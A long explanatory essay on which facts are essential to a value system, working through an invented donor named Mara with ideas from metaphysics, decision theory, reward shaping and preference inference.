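# Which facts are essential to a value system

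## What is being asked when we ask which facts are essential to a value system?

When people learn things, move house or grow old, their values sometimes seem to change and sometimes seem to stay the same. A value system is everything an agent (a person, or anything else that acts on what it wants) cares about, and how it trades those things off. A feature of the agent is essential to its value system if changing that feature would give the agent a different value system, and incidental otherwise. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have proposed several ways to tell essential features from incidental ones, which often give different answers.

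An invented case will make the question easier to handle. Mara gives a tenth of her income to a fund that protects Alder Wood. Five facts about her matter here:

- (A) She believes that a rare owl lives in the wood.
- (B) She believes that nobody has ever felled it.
- (C) She wants this wood kept, not merely one like it.
- (D) She grew up beside it.
- (E) She gives a tenth of her income, not a fifth.

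Which of these could have been different while her values stayed the same? A looks easy to give up. If the owl left and Mara moved her money elsewhere, she would have learned something about the wood, but it would be odd to say her values had changed. C is much harder to give up, since someone who would happily accept a replica planted in the next county seems to care about something else. B, D and E are less obvious, and a test would be useful for cases like these.

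### Value systems, rankings and numbers

In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson defines an agent's "valuational system", a notion close to that of a value system, as the set of considerations that combine with the agent's factual beliefs and probability estimates to yield judgments about what to do, all things considered. This definition excludes beliefs such as A and B. It also excludes some of what people want. Watson describes someone whose aversion to divorce persists out of habit although she sees no justification for staying married, and he holds that a want resting on upbringing alone is not yet a value. If Mara felt a pang at the thought of chainsaws but judged that the pang gave her no reason to do anything, C would be a fact about her desires and not about her values in Watson's sense. The definition is a working one, since Watson admits that it is hard to give an informative account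 of what valuing something is.

Economists and decision theorists usually start from a thinner notion, the preference ordering, which is an agent's ranking of options from better to worse. They commonly require it to be complete, so that the agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. They also commonly require it to be transitive, so that an agent who ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, also ranks X at least as high as Z. Real people's preferences are often incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. Mara may likewise have no ranking of Alder Wood against her sister's career.

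A utility function represents a preference ordering by assigning numbers to outcomes, with a higher number for X than for Y exactly when the agent prefers X to Y. If Mara ranks the wood above a park and the park above a car park, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, and so do 900, 50 and 2, or any others in the same order. The choice between these sets of numbers is clearly incidental, because swapping one for another changes nothing about Mara. But the ordering leaves out how much she prefers one outcome to another, which is roughly what E is about.

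*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which criticises treating human values as preferences when designing AI systems, argues that a preference ordering is not the same thing as a value system, because people construct their preferences out of reasons and values. Suppose Mara's neighbour Tomas also ranks the wood above the park and the park above the car park, but only because trees keep up the price of his house. He and Mara then have the same ranking but clearly different values. A defender of orderings can reply that the list of options was too short, and that the two would rank "the wood stands and house prices fall" differently. It is difficult to say whether a long enough list would always distinguish people who value different things.

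### Three kinds of fact

Facts A to E are of different sorts, and much confusion about "changing one's values" comes from failing to distinguish them. A content fact is a fact about what someone values, such as which wood she wants kept. A supporting belief is a factual belief that a particular valuation depends on. A fact about the holder concerns the agent's psychology or history.

A is a supporting belief, and a change in such a belief can change a preference without changing the underlying valuation. A model proposed by the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey in 1977, and described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, illustrates this. In the model, the utility of a prospect is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the possible worlds in which it comes true. Suppose Mara gives a world where the wood stands with its owl a utility of 10, and one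 where it stands without the owl a utility of 6. If p is her probability that the owl is there, keeping the wood has a utility of 10p + 6(1 − p), or 6 + 4p. Let restoring the river meadow have a utility of 8. At p = 0.9, the wood has a utility of 9.6 and she funds it. At p = 0.1, its utility is 6.4 and she funds the meadow instead. Her ranking of the two projects changes even though she ranks the possible worlds as she did before.

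The model makes this look cleaner than it is, because it holds the utilities of worlds fixed from the outset. It describes what happens once someone has separated belief from valuation, but not how to separate them. B shows why that may be difficult. Suppose a historian shows Mara a record of felling from 1740. She might shrug, in which case B was one consideration among several. Or she might feel that the thing she had been protecting, an untouched wood, had never existed. In that case B both supported her valuation and helped to pick out what she valued, so it sits on the border between a supporting belief and a content fact.

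Of the five facts, C is most clearly a content fact. E is also one to the extent that the tenth reflects how heavily Mara weighs the wood against the other things her money could buy. But the size of her gift also depends on her salary, her rent and what she thinks the fund will do with the money. If her pay doubled, she might give a fifth without weighing anything differently. So it is better to treat E as evidence of a trade-off than as the trade-off itself.

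D is a fact about the holder. It explains how Mara came to care, and whether it is also part of her value depends on what she wants. She could want Alder Wood to be kept, or she could want the wood she grew up beside to be kept, whichever wood that is. In her actual life, both wants lead her to support the same wood. But if she had grown up beside another wood and had the second want, she would have given her money to that one. On the second reading, part of her history is included in what she wants.

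### Essential properties and Fine's objection

Philosophers have long called the properties a thing cannot do without essential and the rest accidental. In the second half of the twentieth century, analytic metaphysicians usually understood this distinction in modal terms, meaning in terms of necessity and possibility. On this reading, a property is essential to a thing if the thing could not exist without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Essential vs. Accidental Properties* uses the running example of Emma, a dog, who could not exist without being a dog. A person's fondness for dogs is accidental, because that person could have existed without it. The definition has to mention existence because Emma might never have been born, and then she would not have been a dog.

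The same entry distinguishes between what a thing could not have lacked and what it cannot lose. Once Socrates had served as an Athenian soldier, he could never lose the property of having been one, but he might never have served. Likewise, nothing can now give Mara a different childhood, so asking whether D "could change" has to mean asking whether she could have had these values if she had grown up somewhere else.

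In *Essence and Modality* (1992, published in 1994), Kit Fine accepts the modal account's claim that a thing must have its essential properties, but denies that every property a thing must have is essential to it. Take Socrates and the set whose only member is Socrates. On the standard view of sets, Socrates could not exist without the set existing and him belonging to it, so the modal account makes membership essential to him. But nobody would need to hear about sets to know what Socrates is. It does seem to be in the nature of the set, however, to contain Socrates. Since necessity holds in both directions but essence in only one, essence must be narrower than necessity.

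In another of Fine's examples, Socrates is necessarily distinct from the Eiffel Tower, though nothing in his nature connects him with it. It is also necessary that if Socrates exists, there are infinitely many prime numbers. Fine also imagines two philosophers who agree on every fact about what is necessary for persons, minds and bodies, but disagree about their essences. One takes the mind and the body to be abstractions from the person, and the other takes the person and the mind to be abstractions from the body.

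A value system can also have features that it could not lack but that are not essential to it. Any system that contains C is necessarily opposed to any system whose holder wants Alder Wood gone. Mara's values could not lack that feature, yet it is no part of what she cares about, since she may never have imagined such a person. The natural way to test whether a feature is essential is to imagine the value system without it and ask whether it is still the same system. If Fine is right, this test can show only that a feature is not essential, because a feature the system could not lose may just always accompany what is essential.

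One reply is to repair the modal account by counting only intrinsic properties, those a thing has because of how it is in itself. This handles the case of Socrates and his set, but it also rules out origins, which some philosophers take to be essential to living things, and would presumably exclude D automatically. Gorman (2005) instead gives up the modal account and argues that whether a feature is essential depends on whether the thing's other features explain it. Mara's opposition to would-be fellers is then accidental, because C explains it, even though no system with C could lack it. This seems to me the more promising model for values, since people do ask which commitments explain the others. However, applying it requires knowing what explains what, and agents are often poor judges of that in their own case.

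### Why neither extreme works

It would save trouble if every feature of a value system were essential, or none.

If every fact about a value system were essential to it, Mara would have a new value system whenever she came to weigh the wood slightly more heavily than she did last year, or settled a trade-off she had never considered. She could not neglect a value she used to hold, or return to it, because no value would last long enough. Meaning holism raises a similar difficulty in the philosophy of language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* defines it as the view that the meanings of our terms are connected so that a change in any one changes all the rest. Critics object that hardly any two people could then mean the same thing by a word. Some holists answer that meanings can be similar without being identical. The same answer is available for values, but it brings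 back the original question, because someone has to say which features count towards the similarity and how much.

Suppose instead that no feature is essential. Then we could change Mara's value system, one incidental feature at a time, into that of a developer who wants the wood cleared, and it would still be the same value system. No two agents would ever differ in values. We could still tell the two systems apart by their owners, as we can with two copies of a book, but that is not what people mean when they say Mara and the developer have different values.

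So some features are essential and some are not, at least if talk of keeping and changing one's values makes sense at all.

### Three things "same values" can mean

Two agents can have value systems of the same type. A newcomer to the village who wants Alder Wood kept for the same reasons as Mara, and weighs it against other goods as she does, shares her values in this sense. If D were essential to the type, no newcomer could share her values, which is hard to believe unless what Mara really wants kept is the wood of her own childhood.

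One agent can also keep the same value system over time. Mara at sixty may still have the value system she had at thirty, even if she has added to it and revised it. History matters here in a way that it does not for types. A stranger whose values exactly matched the younger Mara's would not be carrying on her value system, but the older Mara might be, despite many differences.

Mere similarity is a looser relation than the other two and, unlike them, is not transitive, so a series of small changes can produce something very different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but anybody can taste it between the first and the last. Suppose the weight Mara gives the wood rises until her gift goes from a tenth of her income to a fifth, in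 a thousand steps of a hundredth of a percentage point. Each step leaves her values very similar to what they were, but together the steps double her gift. We could reasonably say that she has kept one value system throughout and that it is now of a different type. The trade-off behind E would then be essential to the type but not to the continuing system.

We also need a measure of similarity. Suppose Mara ranks Alder Wood above the village library and the library above Birch Wood, and then comes to prefer Birch Wood to Alder Wood. Her new preference does not settle where the library goes. Birch Wood could move to the top, which would put the library last, or Alder Wood could drop to the bottom, which would put the library first. Each change reverses exactly two of the three original comparisons, so counting reversals gives no reason to call either new ranking closer to her old values.

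### Where the tests come from

No single field owns the question. Economists meet it when they ask whether tastes change, and decision theorists when they ask what a utility function represents. In ethics it turns up in arguments about which principles are basic, in moral psychology in studies of what makes someone seem a different person, and in writing on artificial agents as the problem of what happens to a goal when the agent's model of the world changes. These literatures seldom cite one another. Between them they supply the following tests and one doubt about the whole exercise:

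- Two agents have the same values if they would make the same choices in every situation.
- A value is essential if its holder would keep it whatever she came to believe about the facts.
- The essential values are the final ones, which the agent holds for their own sake, and not the instrumental ones, which it holds as means to something else.
- What is essential is whatever the agent can still recognise as its goal after its picture of the world has changed.
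- A change preserves a value system if the agent would arrive at it through better information and careful reflection.
- A value is essential if losing it would make its holder a different person.
- Two agents differ in values only where differences in their circumstances, such as prices, income and past experience, fail to explain why they act differently.
- The line may fall in different places for different purposes, a suspicion that draws on the philosopher W. V. Quine's doubt that things have essential features apart from how people describe them.

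## How much can an agent's choices settle?

Under the simplest test, two agents have the same values if they would make the same choices in every situation, so anything that could change without affecting a choice is incidental. The economist Paul Samuelson's idea of revealed preference, from the 1940s, is similar. It derives people's preferences from their choices, on the assumption that they choose rationally. That assumption matters a great deal, but the test clearly succeeds in some cases where there is no need to question it.

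### Zero points, units and rates of trade

Suppose Mara assigns a utility of 10 to the survival of the whole of Alder Wood, 4 to the survival of half of it and 0 to its loss. When every outcome is certain, only the order of these numbers affects her choices. When outcomes are uncertain, more than the order matters. Suppose a court case has a 40% chance of saving the whole wood and a 60% chance of losing it. Its expected utility (the average of the utilities, weighted by their probabilities) is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, so Mara is indifferent between going to court and accepting a deal that saves half the wood for certain. Squaring her utilities gives 100, 16 and 0, which keeps the order. But the court case now has an expected utility of 40 and the deal only 16, so someone with these utilities would go to court.

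A positive affine transformation preserves more of an agent's preferences. It replaces u with u' = au + b, where a is greater than 0. With a = 2 and b = 3, Mara's utilities become 23, 11 and 3. The court case is now worth 0.4 × 23 + 0.6 × 3 = 11, which is still equal to the value of the deal. Comparisons between other gambles also stay the same, because the expected value of au + b is a times the expected value of u, plus b.

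John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the modern theory of expected utility, showed that no other transformation preserves all preferences over gambles. Mara's case shows why. She is indifferent between the deal and a 40% chance of saving the whole wood, so any utility function for her must put "half saved" 40% of the way up from "lost" to "saved". Once we pick numbers for "lost" and "saved", her preferences fix the rest. The choice of those two numbers is incidental, like the choice of zero and unit for a temperature scale.

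Ha, Haddawy and Miyamoto (2013), in *Similarity Measures on Preference Structures, Part II*, call two utility functions "strategically equivalent" when they give rise to the same preferences. They also describe an experiment that uses answers about gambles to recover the gaps in utility between outcomes. Each of 44 students at the University of Michigan answered 42 questions about how many years of healthy life for certain would be as good as an even chance of a shorter or a longer life. If a student answers that 8 years for certain is as good as an even chance of 0 or 20, then u(0) + u(20) = 2u(8), where u is the student's utility function. This puts 8 years halfway between 0 and 20 in utility, though it is less than halfway in time.

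Fact E, the tenth of her income that Mara gives, is different. Suppose she earns 30 (in thousands). She can give nothing, give a tenth and protect 10 acres, or give a fifth and protect 14. Let her utility be the income she keeps plus k times the acres she protects. If k is ½, the three options have utilities of 30, 32 and 31, and she gives a tenth. If k is 1, they have utilities of 30, 37 and 38, and she gives a fifth. No choice of a and b turns the first set of utilities into the second, because a multiplies income and acres alike without changing the rate between them. So k is part of her preferences, whereas a and b only affect how we write them down.

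Ha and colleagues measure the distance between two preference orderings as the probability that they disagree about a randomly drawn pair of options. The two Maras disagree about only one of the three possible pairs, the choice between a tenth and a fifth. If we add ten more projects that both Maras rank in the same way, the distance shrinks, even though the difference in k is unchanged. The distance therefore depends on which options we include, a choice that Ha and colleagues call "a subtle issue".

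A recent definition of a value system depends on the list of options in the same way. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) want software agents to learn people's values from their behaviour. Their paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defines a value system as a ranking of the options in some domain, built from scores for how well each option serves each value. Two scoring functions are equivalent if they produce the same ranking. In their example, a traveller chooses between a short route through a congested city, which scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway, which scores −2.1 and −1.2. If she gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the city scores −5.6 and the motorway −5.4, so she takes the motorway even though it scores lower on efficiency.

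A second traveller who weighs the two values equally also takes the motorway, which scores −3.3 against the city's −3.8. The two travellers therefore have equivalent value-system functions over these routes. But if the end of some roadworks raised the city's efficiency score to −1.6, the first traveller would switch to the city and the second would not. The definition also allows two functions to be equivalent when they rest on entirely different values, as Mara's and Tomas's do, as long as the rankings agree. This may be good enough for predicting choices from the list, but it can tell us whether two agents have the same values only if the list contains everything they could ever face.

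### Rewards that arrive step by step

Many decisions come in sequences, and in these cases more features of a value system are incidental than its zero point and unit. Computer scientists model such cases as Markov decision processes. In state s, the agent takes an action a and moves to a new state s' with a probability that depends on s and a. A reward function R assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy specifies what to do in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

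Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which changes to the rewards leave the optimal policies alone. Their answer uses a potential function Φ, which assigns any number we like to each state. The new reward function is

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

This is potential shaping. Suppose Mara's campaign has to get a petition signed and then win protection for the wood. She gets a reward of 10 when the wood is protected and nothing before, and γ is 0.9. The discounted total from the start is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Now let the potential Φ be 4 in the state where she has the signatures and 0 elsewhere. Getting the signatures earns 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and winning protection earns 10 − 4 = 6. The discounted total is still 3.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 9. If the petition lapses instead, she loses 4, and the discounted total for gaining and losing the signatures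 is 3.6 − 0.9 × 4 = 0. In general, after discounting, each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, so all paths from the same start change by the same amount.

Bonuses that are not based on a potential can change what the agent does. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around its starting point. A potential-based bonus would have penalised it for the half of each lap spent riding away from the goal. Ng and colleagues also proved that, conversely, any change other than potential shaping or positive scaling can make the optimal policy worse unless one knows more about the environment.

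So the timing of the reward need not affect an agent's choices. Someone who is delighted by a signed petition, and correspondingly dismayed if it lapses, can choose exactly as Mara would if she felt nothing until the wood was safe. It is less clear whether the two care about the same things, because one of them seems to care about the petition. Franz Dietrich and Christian List try to capture such differences in their account of the reasons behind choices.

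*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) extended the result by working out which reward functions remain possible after unlimited observation of various kinds. If we know how an agent ranks gambles over whole courses of events, we know its rewards up to positive scaling, potential shaping in which Φ takes the same value k at every starting state, and arbitrary changes to steps that can never occur. This matches the affine result, since the scaling corresponds to a and the shaping, which lowers every total by k, corresponds to b.

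We learn less from choices in a single environment. Suppose that writing to the council gets a reply half the time. One reward function gives 4 for a reply and 0 for silence, and another gives 2 either way. A letter is worth 2 on both, so an agent with either function would always telephone instead if that gave a reward of 3. Then a new clerk starts answering nine letters in ten. A letter is now worth 3.6 on the first function and still 2 on the second, so the first agent writes and the second still telephones. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the odds in a new environment differ from those in the old, two reward functions that were indistinguishable before can make entirely different choices optimal. The result relies on letting rewards depend on how a step turns out, as they do here. A choice-based test therefore has to cover environments with different odds as well as the one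 the agent lives in.

### Belief and value can compensate for each other

So far we have taken the probabilities as given. In practice, an observer has to infer both Mara's beliefs and her utilities from her choices, and a change in one can offset a change in the other, leaving the choices the same.

Suppose Mara thinks the owl is equally likely to be in the wood or to have gone. She is considering three projects: the wood, the river meadow and the village library. The table gives two readings of her probabilities and utilities. The second doubles all her utilities in the state where the owl is in the wood and lowers her probability for that state from 1/2 to 1/3.

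| Project | First reading: utility with owl / without | Expected utility at 1/2 and 1/2 | Second reading: utility with owl / without | Expected utility at 1/3 and 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 10 / 6 | 8 | 20 / 6 | 10⅔ |
| Meadow | 8 / 8 | 8 | 16 / 8 | 10⅔ |
| Library | 7 / 7 | 7 | 14 / 7 | 9⅓ |

Every expected utility on the second reading is 4/3 of the one on the first, so the two readings imply the same choices, including choices among gambles. More generally, we can multiply the utilities in each state by any positive number, divide the probability of that state by the same number, and then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, and the implied choices will stay the same.

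On the first reading, Mara is unsure whether the owl is still there, and its presence makes no difference to how much the meadow or the library matters. On the second, she thinks the owl has probably gone, but everything matters twice as much if it hasn't. The second reading makes her utilities state-dependent, which means that an outcome's worth to her depends on the state of the world in which it occurs. State-dependent utilities are not strange in general, since an umbrella, for example, is worth more in the rain.

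A bet that wins her a pound if the owl is there and loses her a pound if it isn't won't show which reading is right, because she is indifferent to it on both. On the first reading, she thinks she is as likely to win as to lose. On the second, she expects to lose two times in three, but a pound is worth twice as much to her when she wins.

Watching her learn doesn't help us tell the two readings apart either. Suppose she finds a feather that is three times as likely to turn up if the owl is there as if it isn't. Her probability for the owl rises to 3/4 on the first reading and to 3/5 on the second. The wood is then worth 9 against the meadow's 8 on the first reading, and 14.4 against 12.8 on the second, so she funds the wood on both readings.

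Leonard Savage's theory is the standard account of rational choice when the probabilities aren't given. It derives a unique set of probabilities from an agent's choices by assuming that each outcome has the same utility in every state. This assumption is reasonable in many cases, and describing outcomes more fully (being dry, instead of having an umbrella) often makes it more so. But it is an assumption about what Mara cares about, and her choices cannot confirm it.

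Richard Jeffrey's theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied axioms, has a similar gap. An agent in this theory ranks propositions, such as "the wood survives", instead of acts whose outcomes depend on states. Suppose Mara gives survival and loss a probability of 1/2 each, and utilities of 1 and −1, so that her prospects as a whole have a utility of 0. We can represent the same preferences with probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 and utilities of 2/3 and −2. Her prospects as a whole still have a utility of 0, and the ranking of every proposition stays the same. But the second representation describes her as more confident that the wood will survive and as dreading its loss much more. The theory yields a single probability function only if utilities have no upper or lower limit.

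The online essay *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* takes the point further. Preferences that can be represented by a probability function and a utility function can also be represented by two probability functions, which can be mixed until neither is clearly "the beliefs". The essay asks whether the division might be a by-product of human evolution, and leaves the question open. One suggestion in the discussion below it is that the division makes communication easier. If people start from the same probabilities and put their differences into their utilities, one person can report a conclusion to another without sharing all the evidence for it. That would be a good reason to describe Mara one way rather than the other, but it doesn't come from her choices.

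### When the agent may be making mistakes

All these results assume that agents choose well by their own standards. People sometimes don't, and their mistakes can be informative. In a common model, which Skalse and colleagues include in their analysis, people choose the better of two options more reliably when the gap between them is larger. With a reliability parameter β of 1, a person picks the better option 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 3. Her errors therefore reveal how much she prefers one option to another, which error-free choices between guaranteed outcomes do not. But a person with twice the utilities and half the β would make the same errors at the same rate, so these choices alone can't show whether someone has stronger preferences or chooses more reliably.

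In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) give an observer the agent's complete policy, which specifies what it would do in every state. This is all the information a choice-based test could use. They then split the agent into a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and so contains all the agent's skill and biases. The observer must find a pair for which p(R) is the observed policy.

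There are far too many such pairs. Suppose that Mara's policy is to donate when the fund writes to her and to refuse when developers offer her money for her support. The following pairs all yield exactly this policy:

- A competent planner with a reward function that favours keeping the wood.
- An anti-rational planner, which always does the worst it can by its own reward function, with the negative of that reward function. This Mara wants the wood gone and fails every time.
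- An indifferent planner, which produces Mara's policy whatever the reward function is, with a reward of 0 for everything. This Mara wants nothing.
- A planner that always takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever Mara in fact does and 0 for anything else.

Any reward function can fit an agent's policy if we choose a suitable planner. This matters to anyone who wants to help the agent. A helper's regret is the difference between the best result it could have achieved and the result it did achieve, both measured by the agent's real reward function. Applying an earlier result by Tom Everitt and others, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that whatever the helper does, some reward function that fits the evidence would make its regret at least half the maximum possible.

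A scientist with too many hypotheses would normally prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. But if we have a program for any pair that fits Mara, a few extra lines can run its planner on its reward function to produce her policy. A few more can turn that policy into the indifferent pair or the last pair on the list, so neither is ever much more complex than the simplest pair that fits. The anti-rational pair is about as simple as the competent one, because it differs only by two minus signs. Counting the program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem.

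They also claim that the pair we would consider reasonable is much more complex than the simplest one, but this part of the case is weaker because they argue for it without proving it. A reasonable pair has to include the strength of each of a person's biases. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour in different ways. But the reasonable pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate something as complicated as a human policy. The laws of physics are also long when written out, and few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding them. If the reasonable pair is the shortest, the empty pairs would be slightly longer, since we would have to build them out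 of it.

That objection does not help against the anti-rational pair. A program that searches for the lowest number is no longer than one that searches for the highest, so simplicity gives us little reason to prefer either description of Mara. For a flawless agent, the two descriptions seem to be the same hypothesis. If the agent reliably acts to lower some number, the natural conclusion is that we have attached the wrong sign to what it values, as if we had let a be negative in u' = au + b. That conclusion is less convincing for a flawed agent. Suppose Mara regularly lets her gift lapse in January and renews it in March. Either she cares about the wood all winter and procrastinates, or she cares about it less in January. The record of payments is the same in both cases, although she would thank us for a reminder in the first and find it a nuisance in the second.

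### What has to be added to choices

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward function that no observation of behaviour could supply. One example is the assumption that a person is making a mistake if her social security number affects what she pays. People judge one another's motives and lapses all the time, and often agree, so they must already share many such assumptions. A later online essay, *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, argues that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than even her full policy does, so the assumptions have to supply the rest. More data cannot supply it, because no evidence will ever change the relative probability of two theories that make identical predictions, as the related essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*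 points out.

Some of the missing information might come from the agent's internal workings. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens, and he has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and his confidence has persuaded her that he has them. In this hand, the two motives give exactly opposite rewards. If we could read Alice's decision procedure, we might find that it estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, or that it estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are bad. We could then infer her motive, provided that the parts of the procedure mean what they appear to mean. The parts of a human brain, however, have no labels like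 the variable names in a program.

A different approach accepts that assumptions are needed and builds them into a formula. Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, starts from a world that contains only physical structures, with no agents or goals marked out in advance, and asks how to attribute a utility function u to a structure s that exists at a given time. The answer uses Bayes' theorem:

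P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s).

P(u) is how plausible the goal u is initially, and it is higher for simpler goals. P(s | u) is the probability that an approximately rational agent who wanted to maximise u would have chosen to put s there. If many other structures would have served u equally well, each gets a small share of this probability. The formula therefore doesn't imply that everything wants to increase disorder, since almost any structure would increase it.

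In the case of the anti-rational Mara, suppose that keeping the wood and felling it are equally plausible goals at the outset. Suppose also that someone who wanted it kept would be nine times as likely to choose a structure that behaves as Mara does as someone who wanted it felled. The formula then gives keeping the wood a probability of 0.9 and felling it 0.1. It favours the intended reading only because it has a built-in assumption that things are roughly good at getting what they want, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Oesterheld calls the starting probabilities ultimately subjective and denies that there is a true utility function behind the structure for the formula to discover.

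The formula also brings back the problem of scale, which had seemed to be settled. Oesterheld defines the welfare of a structure as the sum of all the candidate utility functions, each weighted by its probability. If each goal is worth 10 when it is achieved and 0 when it isn't, a world with the wood standing gives Mara a welfare of 9, and a world without it gives her 1. Now multiply the utilities for felling by 20. The rescaled function represents the same preferences as before, but the world without the wood now scores 0.1 × 200 = 20, which is more than 9. The unit of a utility function matters only when we add the function to another. Oesterheld notes the same difficulty in adding up the utilities of different individuals, and mentions in passing that they could be put on a common scale by confining them to a fixed interval, such as 0 to 1. That interval would be one more assumption that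 doesn't come from the agent's choices.

### Back to Mara

Suppose we somehow know what Mara believes and where she tends to slip up. Her choices among gambles then determine her utilities completely, apart from a and b. They give us k, the trade-off behind her gift. They also let us measure C, her wish to keep this wood and not merely one like it. We could offer her a perfect replica in the next county, plus a sum for the village library, and raise the sum until she accepts. If five pounds is enough, she cares very little about having this particular wood, and if no sum is enough, C is about as central to her preferences as anything could be.

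Without that knowledge, the test can go wrong in either direction. Two people may want exactly the same thing for the wood and choose differently because only one of them trusts the fund. And the Mara who loves the wood makes the same choices as the Mara with the indifferent planner, who wants nothing. It is hard to think of a better candidate for an essential fact than the difference between caring about something and caring about nothing, yet a behaviourist who holds that values are only patterns of choice would have to call that difference incidental and say that the two Maras have the same values.

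The two Maras differ in a way the behaviourist leaves out. If the first stopped caring about the wood, she would stop giving, whereas the second would carry on. No choice that either makes in any surroundings can reveal this difference, because "every situation" covers changes in the agent's surroundings but not in what the agent wants. The difference lies in how they work, so it is a fact about the holder, the kind of fact a choice-based test was supposed to do without. Even knowing everything about how Mara works might not single out one reward function, and Armstrong has since argued that human values are underdefined.

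We can learn from Mara's choices that her support for the wood depends on A, her belief that the owl lives there, even though we can't learn how likely she thought it was that the owl lived there. On both readings in the table, she prefers the wood to the meadow if she is sure the owl is in the wood, and the meadow to the wood if she is sure it has gone.

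## Is a value essential if no change of factual belief would remove it?

Mara's choices showed that her support for the wood depends on her belief that an owl lives there. This suggests that we can test a person's values by changing her factual beliefs directly and seeing which values remain. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made this test precise in *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments* (1967). He calls a value judgment basic to a person if no conceivable revision of her factual assumptions could make her revise the judgment, and nonbasic otherwise. He returned to the subject in the chapter "Values and choice" of *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970).

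One of Sen's examples is the judgment that a rise in national income, measured at constant prices, means a better economic situation. He asks whether someone who holds this would still hold it if the poor had become poorer and the rich a lot richer. Suppose the poorer half of a country earns 20 and the richer half 80, and a year later they earn 15 and 105. National income has risen from 100 to 120. If that person wouldn't call this an improvement, their judgment was nonbasic. A judgment against killing is basic if the person who holds it would not think killing a human being justifiable in any factual situation.

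People often hold a nonbasic judgment because of a deeper one. Sen imagines someone who says a government should not let the money supply grow faster than national output, because she believes this causes inflation. If an economist refutes her theory, she may fall back on the judgment that governments should not do anything that causes inflation. That judgment may also rest on a factual assumption, such as that inflation wipes out people's savings, and if that assumption also proves false, she may have to fall back again. Sen thought one might hope to reach basic judgments in this way.

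Sen was arguing against the economist Lionel Robbins, as Hilary Putnam recounts in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (2004). Robbins claimed that science can often help people who disagree about means, but that people who disagree about ends can only fight or put up with each other. His example of a disagreement about ends was the morality of charging interest. Sen replied that Robbins had no way of knowing that both sides' judgments about interest were basic. One side might condemn interest only because it thinks lenders ruin the poor, and evidence could change its mind.

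### Why nobody can show that a judgment is basic

Sen concludes that "no value judgment is demonstrably basic". To show that a judgment is basic, we would have to know that the person would keep it in every conceivable set of circumstances. Nobody has considered them all, including the person herself, so asking her does not settle the matter. We can show that a judgment is nonbasic, however, by finding one set of circumstances in which she would give it up.

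The number of cases to check doubles with each factual belief that might bear on a value. If 20 beliefs, each either true or false, might bear on Mara's wish to keep the wood, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million, and she might keep her wish in all but one. Testing the beliefs one at a time would take only 20 questions, but it would miss changes that remove the wish only in combination. For example, her wish might survive the owl's departure or a record of felling, but not both. If it survives every change that seems relevant, it is reasonable to treat it as basic until someone thinks of a better question.

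Showing that a judgment is nonbasic is easier, but the evidence can still mislead. If Mara predicts that she would stop caring about the wood without its owl, she may be wrong about herself. And if learning that the owl is gone makes her too miserable to think about trees at all, the news has caused her to change without giving her a reason to, so it doesn't show that her value depended on her belief about the owl.

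### What Mara still wants

If Mara learns that the owl has gone, she moves her money to the river meadow, so her judgment that the money should go to the wood was nonbasic. But she may still want the wood to stand and the owls to do well wherever they are now. Her belief that the owl lived in the wood strengthened her wish to keep the wood, and the wish remains without that belief.

B, her belief that nobody has ever felled the wood, is harder. If she still wants Alder Wood kept after learning of the historian's record from 1740, her wish has survived this change too. If she loses interest in Alder Wood, she might look for a wood that really is untouched, which would suggest that she had wanted untouched woods kept all along. Or no other wood might interest her, because she had wanted only this one, and only because she believed it untouched.

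This last possibility poses a difficulty for the test. If she would give up C, her wish to keep this wood and not merely one like it, on reading the record, then C is nonbasic, even though it looked like the clearest content fact of the five. If only basic judgments are essential, she could care about one wood for forty years, then stop caring about any wood, and still have the same value system.

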